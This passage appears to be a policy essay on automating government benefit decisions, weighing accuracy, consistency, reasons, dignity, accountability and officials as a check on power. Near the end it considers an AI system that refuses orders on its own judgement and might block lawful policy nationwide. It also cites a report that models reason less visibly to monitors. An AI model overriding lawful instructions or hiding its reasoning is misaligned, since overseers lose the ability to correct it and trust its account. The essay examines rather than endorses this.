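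The warehouse worker's claim is a difficult case of this kind because no independent test shows exactly how much work she can still do. Comparing the system's answers with those of past examiners, as evaluators will be tempted to do, measures its agreement with officials and can't show that it is better than they are. Evaluators could instead use an outcome that is easy to count, such as whether she has a job a year later. Solove and Matsumi object that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable data and so change the decision itself. Here the system might predict very well who returns to work, even though the legal test is whether a claimant is able to work.

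### Deciding like cases alike

Two workers with the same injury and the same medical evidence can get different decisions because their files went to different examiners. Coglianese and Lai cite large differences between the officials who decide disability claims, and similar differences among the judges who hear the appeals. Huq cites Chen and Eagel's finding that factors relevant to the case explained only about a third of asylum outcomes. With a single system for the whole country, the result would no longer depend on which official decided the case.

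This argument has an advantage over the one from accuracy, because it doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. If one worker gets the benefit and another in the same circumstances doesn't, something has gone wrong even if experts disagree about which decision was right.

Consistency is worth much less without accuracy, though, since a system that refused every claim would also treat everyone alike. If one official wrongly refuses a worker's claim, another may approve it at reconsideration, but running the same system again will probably repeat the mistake. Coglianese and Lai reply that an agency can correct one shared algorithm more easily than it can retrain many people, which is a real benefit if somebody notices the error.

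Software does not guarantee consistency either. Large language models can give different answers when the same facts are worded differently, so an agency would have to test for this. Two claims may also look identical only because their files leave out what distinguishes them.

An agency can also make its officials more consistent without replacing them, as the Social Security Administration has done with its judges. Bello y Villarino suggests software that monitors officials' decisions and alerts the official or the person affected when a decision departs from previous practice. If that worked, it would achieve much of the equal treatment expected of full automation while leaving the decision to a person.

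### When a human step adds errors

Adding a person to an accurate system may not improve its decisions, even though two checks seem better than one. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price call it a trap to respond to worries about an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the process. The person may lack the strengths the algorithm needs. Solove and Matsumi, who are critical of automation, agree that people often review algorithmic output badly.

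Human review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *s* is the share of its correct results that they wrongly overturn. A more accurate system leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more correct results to overturn, so review helps only if they overturn a smaller share of those results. If reviewers correct half of all errors and the system is wrong in 10 percent of cases, review reduces errors as long as they overturn fewer than about 5.6 percent of its correct results. If the system is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, the limit falls to about 1 percent.

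Appeals can also increase the total number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?* gives the example of school grades. If mainly wealthy parents object, and their children deserved the low grades, flawed human reviewers may raise those grades.

But the charge that a human step knowingly harms claimants, which applies when officials may overturn any result, is much weaker when they review only the refusals in a benefits programme. Any new mistake they make is then a wrongful grant, which costs public money but leaves no claimant without an income.

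### When a human step adds delay

Delay does harm even when the final decision is correct. If 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit and each waits six months for an official to decide, they spend a combined 500 years without money they are legally owed. Coglianese notes that some people wait years for administrative decisions, and thinks much of the public might prefer an automated system to such waits. A claimant could sensibly choose a faster decision with a slightly higher risk of error, especially if she could appeal.

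Poor automation can lengthen the wait instead. Employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs told Hogan (2026) that a tool designed to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits (*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*). Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has been testing AI to approve some treatments in advance, and CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes the resulting problems. These cases show that an agency can't assume fast software will save time, since staff and claimants then have to deal with its mistakes, though neither case counts against a system that is reliable.

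Much of the delay may also have little to do with the official who decides. While examiners still decide claims, the Social Security Administration is expanding a network that delivers complete medical records within seconds or minutes, and an agency official said it helps cut processing times significantly (Robles, 2026, *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing*).

Speed matters most to claimants who should be paid, so an agency could get most of the benefit by automating approvals and leaving refusals to officials. A quick refusal lets the claimant appeal sooner, but that is a smaller gain. The argument from delay therefore supports automating approvals more strongly than automating every decision.

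### Why the law asks for humans when the stakes are high

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it perverse that lawmakers insist more on human involvement as the stakes rise, because mistakes do the most harm in those cases. Lobel counts hundreds of bills, reports and orders that would restrict AI, and virtually none that would require it where it has proved safer or more consistent. Lobel blames a double standard, in which people judge machines by their failures and overlook how often humans fail. Lobel would compare the two on six points: performance, availability at scale, opacity, how easily people can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. Where the machine does better, Lobel argues, people should have a right to demand it and authorities a duty to use it, and the law should sometimes forbid human intervention.

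Aviation already has a rule of this sort. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. But everyone in aviation wants the same outcome, and a collision or near miss is hard to overlook. A wrongful refusal of benefits looks just like a correct one in the agency's records, and may never be discovered if the claimant gives up. High stakes make accuracy more valuable, but they also make it more dangerous to rely on a system whose errors are hard to see, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence in such cases.

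Lobel's criticism succeeds against laws that forbid automated decisions whatever the evidence, such as Finland's ban on decisions by machine-learning systems. Even there, it shows only that the ban needs a justification other than accuracy. In *Algorithmic Administration as Constitutional Governance*, Coglianese and Lobel (2024) go further, suggesting that constitutional values may give the public a claim to have government use AI, rather than a right to be free of it.

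### Choosing a worse process because humans run it

In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city gave in to community pressure, went back to human judgement, and found far fewer defective pipes. Woods's *Robophobia* catalogues many forms of bias against machine decision-makers and argues for reducing that bias. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide.

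A patient who chooses a human doctor over a more accurate machine accepts the added risk personally, as would a claimant who opted out of a machine decision. But an authority that keeps the less accurate process imposes that risk on everyone, and some people's preference for human officials is a weak reason to do so.

Bello y Villarino argues that a government may choose a policy even when its own software shows that another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. He says it should then give fuller reasons than usual, run its preferred policy through the same software, and publish the results. Such a choice can be reasonable. In one example, a first education policy raises the results of both rich and poor students by 10 percent, while a second costs the same and raises rich students' results by 7 percent and poor students' by 9 percent. Although the second helps both groups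 less, a government with a legal duty to reduce inequality might have to prefer it, or else adopt the first and reduce inequality by other means.

Whether a process is worse on every measure therefore depends on which measures are included. Officials might be slower, more expensive and less accurate than a machine and still give claimants something that nobody has measured. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that legitimacy is not a "luxury add-on to accurate decision systems", and connects it with reasons, participation and review. The law limits agencies even where they know more than the courts and Congress, as *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out, so an agency has never gained the power to make a decision just by being better at it.

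If defenders of human officials can name such a benefit, they can argue that it is worth some additional errors. They cannot justify a wrongful refusal to the person refused just by saying that a human made the decision.

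## What the person affected may be owed besides a correct result

Suppose a machine that never makes mistakes refuses the warehouse worker's disability claim. No such machine exists, but imagining one helps to separate objections about errors, which better software could answer, from other objections to automated decisions. If she would still have good grounds for complaint, the state owed her something besides accuracy.

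The test works best for decisions where the law dictates the result. Where the law leaves room for discretion, a machine could stay within the law every time and people could still object to its choices.

### A blocked application and an unexplained refusal

Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compares how legal systems in Europe, the United States and China would treat two invented applicants. One, Mrs Ratatouille, owns a restaurant and applies on a government platform for a bonus meant for businesses that lost money in the Covid pandemic. A page appears stating that she is ineligible, and the platform won't let her correct, cancel or resubmit the form. When she asks the responsible office, staff tell her that the page was the formal refusal. Nobody heard her case before or after the refusal, which contained no reasons.

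The story is based on a real Dutch case. An authority in Amsterdam at first denied that a refusal of Covid support on a digital form was a decision, but the district court ruled that it was. Most legal systems let people challenge only formal decisions in court, so Mrs Ratatouille could lose access to court as well as a hearing and a statement of reasons.

Almost every country in the comparison would give her a right to know why she got no money. The UK, however, has no absolute duty to give reasons, so she would have to rely on a general requirement of fairness there. In most of the countries, it makes little difference whether the software is rule-based or uses machine learning.

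Even if the platform applied the criteria perfectly, Mrs Ratatouille still can't tell whether her losses were too small, the fund had run out, or she typed a figure in the wrong box. If she made that mistake, flawless software would still base its decision on the wrong figure.

Ms Tramp wants a licence to sell newspapers and maps at a kiosk. An AI program gives the local authority an opinion based on population density, traffic, and her personal and financial circumstances. The authority denies her the licence, saying only that granting it would be against the public interest, and refuses to let her see the program.

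The authority formally made this decision itself, yet Ms Tramp is hardly better off than Mrs Ratatouille. A right to a human decision might give her no more than an official's signature. She needs proper reasons, and countries disagree about how much an authority must disclose. Conticelli reports that in the United States the interests of private developers generally prevail over requests to see their software, while Italian courts treat commercial secrecy as secondary. Under the Austrian approach, she must be able to understand which factors led to the refusal but may not need the source code. This approach is probably the most useful to her, since few kiosk owners could work out from source code why the traffic counted against them.

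### The right to be heard

People often know things about their own cases that an authority doesn't. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

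Huq doubts that such cases justify a right to a human decision. Many laws fix in advance which facts count, so an applicant's other reasons make no difference. A driver can't excuse breaking a 50-mile-an-hour limit by showing that 60 was safe. Even a vague standard tends to become a set of detailed rules once an authority has applied it thousands of times. If a system lacks relevant information, Huq would rather the authority improved the system for everyone than corrected results only for those who complain.

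The point about fixed rules doesn't help Taylor, because her result was wrong and she wasn't asking anyone to consider an unusual fact. Similarly, the warehouse worker might accept the earnings limit but explain that the wages on her record belong to somebody else. Huq is right that an authority should repair a faulty system, but repairing it next year would not house Taylor now. The authority may also learn of the fault only because she complained, and Huq accepts that reviewing individual cases can help find such faults.

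A machine could not avoid every error unless it could learn about the misplaced wages, and the obvious way is to ask the warehouse worker. Hearing people is therefore part of deciding accurately, but that doesn't mean a person must do the listening. When Huq wrote in 2020, most decision software could not process an explanation its designers hadn't expected. A language model can now read the worker's letter, ask her about it and reconsider the claim.

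Some lawyers and philosophers think that people also have an interest in taking part even when nothing they say could affect the result. They connect this interest with self-worth, or with the reasons citizens have to obey the law. Huq replies that American law protects it less than it seems to. The constitutional right to a lawyer mainly lets defendants choose who speaks for them, and those who represent themselves must follow strict formal rules. Legislatures also change people's rights without hearing each person affected. But Huq admits to having no complete answer to the view that the state's authority simply depends on personal participation.

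The comparison with legislation is weak in the warehouse worker's case. A statute applies to everyone it describes, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it, but a refusal is a decision about her alone. It seems reasonable that the state should ask for her side before deciding, even if it expects to learn nothing. A short exchange would be enough, and a machine could conduct it unless she is also owed understanding by another person.

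### Dignity

Critics of automation often say that it offends human dignity. Huq warns that "dignity" explains little until someone defines it, and cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. A more definite idea is Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court drew on a similar idea in 2006 when it overturned a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. The court objected that the law treated people as objects and took away their rights.

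A correct refusal of benefits is different, because the agency is not sacrificing the warehouse worker for anyone else. Mrs Ratatouille has a stronger claim that the state treated her as an object, because the platform gave her no chance to respond. A hearing and an explanation would address much of that complaint, even if software provided both.

Huq also questions whether officials respect people more than machines do. In a busy benefits office, a claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in a few minutes and might dislike her. Someone with a psychiatric illness could easily find it less humiliating to type the details into a form. Others would find the form more humiliating, which is a reason to let claimants choose but not to forbid machine decisions for everyone.

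Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to achieve any of its purposes, including protecting dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency instead, and thinks that keeping humans in the loop isn't enough to do this. For the warehouse worker, this would mean focusing less on who signed the refusal and more on what she can do about it.

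### What a refusal letter explains

Suppose the agency refuses her claim at the fifth step. According to the letter, she can no longer do warehouse work, but a scan in March showed no pressure on her nerves and her surgeon recorded normal strength in both legs. The agency therefore finds that she can sit for six hours of a working day and lift ten pounds, and that at 45, with a high-school education, she could adjust to a desk job.

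This letter lets her object that she had a bad fall in May, after the scan, or that the surgeon tested her strength but not how long she could sit. If she finds nothing wrong with its reasons, she still knows what would have to change before a new claim could succeed. That would be useful even if the machine never erred. Without reasons, she would also have to take the machine's accuracy on trust.

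Huq points out that states often act without giving reasons. Legislatures don't have to justify their statutes, and the US Supreme Court can decline to hear a case without explanation. Where an authority does need reasons, Huq argues that designers have already built them into the system through their choices of data and purpose. Some decisions also need very little explanation. AUSPUBLAW gives the example of a traffic ticket when a video shows the driver driving through a red light.

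The designers' reasons can't replace the letter, however. They might explain why the agency generally relies on scans, but not why this scan shows that this woman can sit for six hours.

Coglianese thinks that American agencies could usually meet their duty to give reasons by explaining in general how a system works and showing that it performs as intended. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature needs an accurate thermometer but doesn't need to explain how it works. But the company can compare the thermometer's reading with the legal limit. If the agency tells the warehouse worker only that a well-tested system scored her too low, she has nothing to compare with the legal test for disability.

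The letter may also fail to describe what led to the refusal, whether a person or a language model wrote it. A human examiner might have formed a view after seeing a gap in her treatment, and found the March scan only when looking for something to cite. Huq observes that people can't fully explain how they reach their own decisions, and that other people's minds are as opaque as machine-learning tools. If a language model wrote the same letter, the scan might also have had little influence on the result. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

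So neither the examiner's letter nor the model's is a reliable account of what caused the decision, but the agency can check them in different ways. A supervisor can ask the examiner what mattered most, though the answer may be honest, mistaken or evasive. With the model, the agency can remove the scan from the file and run the claim again, many times if the answers vary. If the model refuses the claim just as often, the scan probably made little difference. The agency can't run this test on an examiner who has already seen the scan. Even with the model, the test can show that a document mattered without showing why, and it may miss the scan's influence if other papers in the file repeat what the scan showed.

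### Holding machines to the standard for officials

Some European legal scholars think the law should not require a causal account of how a machine reached its decision, since it has never required one from officials. An authority must state the facts and legal grounds that support its decision, but it doesn't have to describe what happened in a caseworker's brain. In Denmark, for example, a parent who cares for a seriously ill child at home can claim compensation for lost earnings. If the authority refuses because the illness isn't serious enough, it must explain how the child's condition falls short of what the statute requires. These scholars would apply the same standard to a decision produced with AI.

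The proposal gives the parent an explanation in ordinary language that a court can test against the statute, and the authority can't excuse a poor explanation by saying its software is complicated. In a bound decision this may be nearly all that anyone needs, because a refusal is right, whatever prompted it, if the facts in the letter are true and the law requires a refusal on those facts.

An explanation that only justifies the result is less adequate when the same facts would have permitted a different one. The authority in Ms Tramp's case could write an excellent letter about traffic and the number of kiosks nearby, even though the AI had marked her down mainly because she was poor. The letter might give valid grounds for a refusal but mislead her about why she was refused. Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful as well as sufficient.

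It would be reasonable to require evidence that the reasons given in a model's letters usually affect its results, even though officials can hide their motives and nobody can demand the same evidence of them. One reason for the stricter test is that a prejudiced official affects one set of cases, while a model in national use could repeat the same prejudice everywhere. Another is that the authority can test a model much more easily than a person.

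The same scholars suggest a blind comparison in which a person and a machine each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, then bases the final decision on the more convincing one. This would expose badly reasoned drafts and keep a person involved in every case. But language models can write persuasively for a wrong result, so the official would need to check the case file as well as compare the drafts.

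### One claimant or one of a type

The warehouse worker might say that the agency should judge her, not people like her. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) calls this individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns distinguishes it from consistency and non-discrimination, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) makes a similar objection to predictive algorithms in court, which draw their authority from patterns in whole populations. Geddes considers this incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

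Huq replies that good human judgement often relies on generalisations too, and that designers can give a machine the same individual evidence that an official would see. The law also sorts people by type. At the third step of the American disability test, an examiner approves anyone whose impairment matches the official list, without asking whether that person could hold a job. If treating someone as one of a type were always wrong, this shortcut would be wrong too, even though it helps the people it covers.

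Evidence about a person still differs from evidence about similar people. Huq illustrates this with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. Huq thinks the difference matters for deterrence, since penalties can't deter people if the penalties don't depend on what those people did. But deterrence is the state's interest, so Huq doesn't think it gives the individual a right.

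Claimants also seem to have an interest in being judged on evidence about themselves. If the agency refuses the warehouse worker because 90 percent of people with her injury can do a desk job, nothing about her own back could have changed the answer, whereas a different scan might have changed a decision based on her own scan. A machine that never erred would meet this concern, because a system that only matched people to types would get unusual cases wrong.

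Accuracy is harder to define when a decision depends on judging whether two people's situations are really alike. Two claimants might each have gone a year without seeing a doctor, one because her back had improved and the other because she couldn't afford it. *Proceed with Caution* argues that algorithms treat people unfairly when they fail to capture how social injustice has affected people differently, and that correcting this takes deliberative capacities only humans have. The second claim is less secure because language models can point out that a gap in treatment may reflect poverty. But recognizing that difference doesn't determine how much weight to give it, and sometimes the law doesn't either.

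Having people review only some cases creates a further problem. Binns warns that if officials apply their judgement unevenly, individual justice will be uneven too. An agency that sends 100 of every 1,000 claims to examiners has to explain to the other 900 claimants why no person reviewed theirs.

### Empathy and mercy

Coglianese thinks that existing American law can largely accommodate automated government, but worries that such a government could be accurate and fair and still lack feeling. The due process test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* gives almost no weight to listening or concern. Coglianese favors a right to human empathy over a right to a human decision, because human decisions are not always empathetic and people would have to accept officials' mistakes along with their sympathy. When enough is at stake, an agency would have to provide people who listen to claimants and help them,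 even if a machine makes the decision. Automation might free staff to do this. By one estimate that Coglianese cites, contact with the public and other outsiders takes only 2 percent of US federal employees' time.

The case for giving people a human who will listen holds even if the machine makes no mistakes, because a correct refusal can still leave someone afraid of losing her home. But an official who can only listen may be of little use. If a warehouse worker whose claim was refused mentions a fall she had in May, she needs someone who can get the claim reconsidered as well as sympathize.

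Huq is more doubtful about empathy, because giving officials more room to act on their feelings also gives them more room for bias. Huq also argues that personal contact alone can't replace the strategic compassion that achievements such as Britain's National Health Service required. These concerns are good reasons not to let sympathy decide claims, but Coglianese's proposal doesn't do that.

Mercy is different because it changes the result. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. This can't be an objection to automating bound decisions, because officials have no power to show mercy in those either. For example, an examiner who approves an ineligible claimant out of pity makes a wrongful grant.

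Mercy matters where the law allows leniency, as when a tax office may waive a penalty. If the office programs its software to waive every first penalty, it has adopted a milder rule but has not forgiven any individual, which gives some force to the claim that automated systems cannot show mercy. The claim is less clearly right about a language model that reads each taxpayer's plea and waives some penalties. A philosopher might deny that this is mercy, but the taxpayer would save as much money as if an official had waived the penalty.

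Huq replies that nobody has a right to mercy, so the hope of mercy can't support a right to a human decision. But people can have a right to ask for something without having a right to get it. A prisoner with no right to a pardon might still have a fair complaint if nobody able to grant one ever read the petition.

There may also be a wider loss. Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to move courts away from "equitable justice", meaning discretionary moral judgement, and towards "codified justice". Leniency could then become rarer without any legislature voting to restrict it. They expect the greatest effect in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, so the loss would be smaller in a benefits office where rules dictate most decisions.

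### Whether the decision-maker must be able to change places

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgement with an argument meant to hold even if machines outperform people. They think it plausible that humans catch some of a machine's worst errors for now, but expect this reason for involving humans to weaken as technology improves. They appeal instead to democratic equality, arguing that people who judge others should be open to the effects of such judgements themselves, so that the two sides could in some meaningful sense change places. A juror, for instance, could one day be a defendant. A machine can't be imprisoned or left without an income, so it fails this requirement however accurate it is, and they would accept robot judges only once there were robot defendants.

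Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to other goals, which AI judges might achieve without it. One goal could be to stop a privileged group from imposing burdens it will never bear. A machine has no privileges to protect, and the people who approve its use may need disability benefits themselves one day.

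Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that approving a general system isn't the same as judging a person, and that equality between judge and judged matters in itself. That position is consistent, but if officials make more mistakes than the machine, some people will wrongly lose benefits so that everyone can have a decision-maker who might have been in their place.

The argument also fits juries better than administrative authorities. Jurors are ordinary citizens, whereas officials do the same job for years and rarely change places with the public. Tax officials pay tax themselves, and a disability examiner could become disabled. But an official who decides asylum claims is usually a citizen of the country and can't seek asylum there. If role-reversibility requires a real chance of changing places, most human asylum officials don't meet the requirement either. If they only need to imagine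 being a refugee, the requirement is close to empathy, which a claimant might get from someone other than the decision-maker.

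## Responsibility, value choices and power over the state

Even if every claimant were content with a machine that decided correctly, sent letters that made sense, and left anyone free to talk to a person, other citizens might still object. The state acts in their name, and they have to live with the way it uses its power. A claimant can't settle these objections by agreeing to a machine decision, because they aren't hers alone.

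### Who answers for a decision nobody made

Idaho's health and welfare agency built a software tool to decide how much home care disabled people would receive, and the tool drastically cut their hours. When the claimants' lawyers asked staff how the agency had built it, each employee said somebody else was responsible, and eventually, one lawyer recalled, "everyone was pointing around in a circle". In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2020) describe the case as part of a wider pattern in which American agencies could not explain or control their own software.

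Making the agency liable solves part of this problem. If software wrongly refuses the warehouse worker's claim, a court can order the agency to pay what it owes her, as it could after an official's mistake. She gets her money even if nobody establishes who was at fault. But taxpayers provide that money, and the people who chose and tested the software may lose nothing.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that accountability also depends on people who respond to rewards and penalties. The threat of losing their freedom or careers affects how officials work, but a machine has no career to lose. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost an "ethics sink". They say AI doesn't have to create one, and blame choices about the technology and the institution. They want authorities to keep clear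 lines of responsibility from staff up to elected politicians. Finland attempts this with rules on recording who prepares, approves and checks an automated process.

The manager who approved the system never saw the warehouse worker's file and so can't answer for refusing her, but individual responsibility in a human office is also more limited than it looks. Schmitz and Bryson point out that officials accept limits on their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. Nobody will punish a careful examiner for misreading an ambiguous scan. The public can fairly demand that someone find out why the mistake happened and that anyone who was careless answer for it, and it can demand the same of the people who run a machine.

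If the machine is highly reliable and its managers have been careful, some of the remaining errors will be nobody's fault, as with some human errors. The larger difference is scale, because one manager who ignores a warning about the software could harm thousands of claimants. That is a good reason to give the manager heavier duties than any single examiner has.

Adding a person to sign each decision can make responsibility less clear. A referee in Nevada who has five minutes to approve a draft ruling might take the blame for an error she had no real chance of catching, while the managers who set the pace escape it.

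### Whether a machine may use an official's power

An accurate machine doesn't have the authority to make government decisions unless the law grants it. Similarly, a retired judge might decide disability claims better than anyone at the agency, but she can't grant one because the law hasn't given her that power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* illustrates this difference between performance and authority with social media, which let far more people publish but still provoked a dispute over why a few companies should set the rules for public speech.

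A legislature can close the legal gap by authorising automated decisions, as German law requires for each type of decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for more than a statute because it defines legitimacy by whether people recognise power as rightful. It recommends that bodies the public already accepts make the rules, that reasons be given in a familiar form, and that decisions be open to impartial review. An authority could meet all these conditions and still let a machine make the initial decision. A weakness of this definition is that a system people came to trust would count as legitimate even if it did not deserve their trust.

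Calo and Citron raise a deeper problem about why agencies have power at all. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but the Supreme Court lets Congress pass much of the work to agencies, reasoning that it couldn't otherwise do its job in a complicated world. Agencies are supposed to build expertise, respond quickly when conditions change and adapt policies to particular cases. Courts have deferred to agencies' judgement for much the same reasons.

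An agency that hands its decisions to software its staff don't understand gives up these advantages, because its officials can't explain the results or adjust them when circumstances change. Calo and Citron ask why Congress shouldn't then do without the agency and hire the software company.

In an earlier article, Coglianese and David Lehr defended handing decisions to algorithms. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power, and they argued that a machine-learning system always has one because its designers must specify a goal. They also thought it safer to give public power to algorithms than to private companies, because algorithms have no interests of their own. Calo and Citron doubt that a quantity for software to maximise resembles a principle for guiding officials. More importantly, they reply that Coglianese and Lehr apply the legal test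 for delegation without asking about the reasons behind it. A system might pass the test even though the agency no longer has the expertise that justified giving the agency power.

This argument is strong against the systems in their article, which were often inexpert and wrong. It is less clear that it works against a machine that makes better decisions than officials do. If Congress delegates power because it wants expert decisions, it has some reason to welcome a more expert decision-maker. The agency would then need different expertise, in choosing, testing and correcting the system. Calo and Citron accept that officials could acquire this expertise, and that designers could build systems that leave room for discretion and change with conditions. After two decades of failures, they are sceptical that this will happen, but their scepticism is about how agencies behave, so a well-run agency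 could overcome it.

American law has also changed since they wrote. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what statutes mean, so agencies no longer have that kind of deference to lose by automating. But courts still defer to agencies' findings of fact, and disability claims depend mostly on facts.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a new basis for this trust, called "deference to audit". Agencies would keep a file on each AI system recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. Courts would then check whether the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would rely less on the general expertise of the agency's officials. A system's performance would therefore affect how closely courts examine its decisions, which hardly any existing law provides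 for. The proposal works best for decisions such as the earnings check, where auditors can establish the right answer.

### Value choices inside the system

Automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system, and a political choice can then look like a technical one to the public. Suppose a system scores disability claims by how likely they are to qualify, and the agency has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50, the system wrongly refuses 40 claims in every 1,000 and wrongly grants 20. With a cut-off of 40, it wrongly refuses 20 and wrongly grants 60.

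A contractor told to minimise errors will choose a cut-off of 50, because it produces 60 errors instead of 80. This higher cut-off prevents 40 wrongful grants but refuses 20 more people who qualify. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant. Engineers have no special knowledge of that, and voters may well disagree with the contractor.

A court found that Idaho's agency adopted its tool knowing that up to 15 percent of recipients would not get enough funding. Calo and Citron argue that if an agency wants to cut care for some people, it should say so openly and not hide the decision in software. Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 rules that had never gone through the normal public comment procedure. Some contradicted the law, a mistake that a reliable system would not make. But a statute always leaves gaps, and programmers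 who fill them are making policy even when they do it sensibly.

Human officials make the same trade-offs, often without noticing. Some examiners give claimants the benefit of the doubt more readily than others, and none of them has to announce a policy. A single cut-off is much easier to publish, debate and change than the habits of several thousand people, and the legislature could set it by vote. In this respect automation could increase democratic control, provided the law requires agencies to disclose these choices.

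Disclosure would have to continue once the system is in use, since an update can change how it treats claimants. Caputo suggests that if a change to a model amounts to changing the rule it applies, the agency would have to follow the legal procedure for changing a rule.

Large language models make disclosure harder. A scoring system has a cut-off that someone chose, whereas a language model may resolve doubtful claims in ways nobody at the agency chose. Some of its tendencies come from the company that trained it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* notes that developers write "constitutions" and other guardrails that shape their models' behaviour around the world. An opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), objects that private firms make decisions of constitutional importance "behind closed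 doors".

An agency could uncover some of these tendencies by testing. It could give the model hundreds of invented claims, vary the strength of the medical evidence, and see how much doubt leads to a refusal. If the model was stricter than the legislature wanted, the agency could add an instruction and test again. That would make one choice explicit, but the agency can only test for choices it has thought of.

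### Officials as a check on the government

Suppose a minister orders a benefits agency to stop paying people from a region that voted for the opposition. Thousands of officials would have to carry out the order. Some would refuse, some would work slowly or ask for written instructions, and one might leak it to a newspaper. If a single AI system decided every claim, the minister might need only a few engineers to comply.

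Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials' different moral outlooks help keep a bureaucracy stable. Officials correct and complement one another, and their differences allow some to question instructions or expose wrongdoing. If 10,000 officials receive an unlawful order and only one in 100 resists, 100 people still resist, whereas copies of one AI system will usually all comply or all refuse.

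Better performance doesn't answer this objection, because a machine that made no clerical mistakes would also be efficient at carrying out an order to stop payments to a disfavored region. Schmitz and Bryson contrast the objection with an older argument that officials need discretion because nobody can write instructions for every case. More capable software could handle the cases that instructions miss, but it threatens the variety of outlooks among staff. They warn that AI could weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist extreme policies, including those that arrive through legitimate channels.

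One objection is that these officials are unelected. Officials who can delay an unlawful order can also delay a lawful one, and an examiner who thinks disability benefits are too generous can quietly reject doubtful claims. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant carried out a superior's order as if it matched his own convictions. A machine could come closer to that ideal than any person, and so follow the legislature's instructions more exactly.

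Schmitz and Bryson accept that there is a trade-off. Bureaucracies are supposed to implement the law faithfully and to preserve the state's ability to serve the public over the long term, and a change that helps with the first task can damage the second.

The reply also assumes that the machine follows the legislature. In practice it follows whoever controls its settings, normally the government of the day. An obedient machine is an advantage when the minister wants what the statute says. But if the minister wants to ignore the statute, officials who know the law may be the first people able to object, and a court may not hear about it for months.

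Human resistance is not a dependable safeguard either. Officials may carry out an unlawful order because they fear for their jobs, agree with it or don't realise that it is unlawful. Caputo reports that new rules in the United States in 2026 moved some career officials into posts from which the government can dismiss them at will. The protection a country loses by automating depends on how free its officials are to refuse.

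### A machine that refuses unlawful orders

Engineers could try to build the refusal into the system. It might, for example, reject any new rule for deciding claims that doesn't cite a published law, or stop if its instructions single out a region or an ethnic group. A system that interprets the law better than most officials might detect an unlawful instruction sooner.

However, a government can replace a machine that refuses. Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, clashed with the US government in February 2026 because it would not let the government use its product for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece critical of the government, the government designated the company a threat to the national security supply chain and barred it from government contracts, and other AI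 companies quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not. In this case the company refused rather than the machine, but a government could get around a machine's refusal just as easily if another supplier sold one that complied. A government can replace its officials too, though replacing thousands of them takes time and attracts attention.

It is also unclear who should decide when the machine refuses. If the government decides, the machine is no check on the government. If the developer decides, a private company gains a veto over elected politicians. If the machine relies on its own judgement, it might block a lawful policy it considered harmful, and such a mistake could stop every payment in the country at once.

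A more modest design would make secrecy difficult but leave it to people to refuse orders. The system could send every change in its instructions to a court, a parliamentary committee and an independent auditor before the change takes effect. This would be a better substitute for officials who leak orders than for those who refuse to carry them out. It would work only if those bodies were independent and the government couldn't switch off the reporting, so the country would still need some people willing to stand up to a minister.

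Huq similarly argues that a liberal democracy benefits from having somebody at the end of the process who can second-guess those in authority, but that another part of the political system can do this instead of the official who decides the individual case. This is persuasive where courts and legislatures are strong. Where they are weak, the officials may be the only check left, and automating their work would be more dangerous.

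### Losing the ability to check the system

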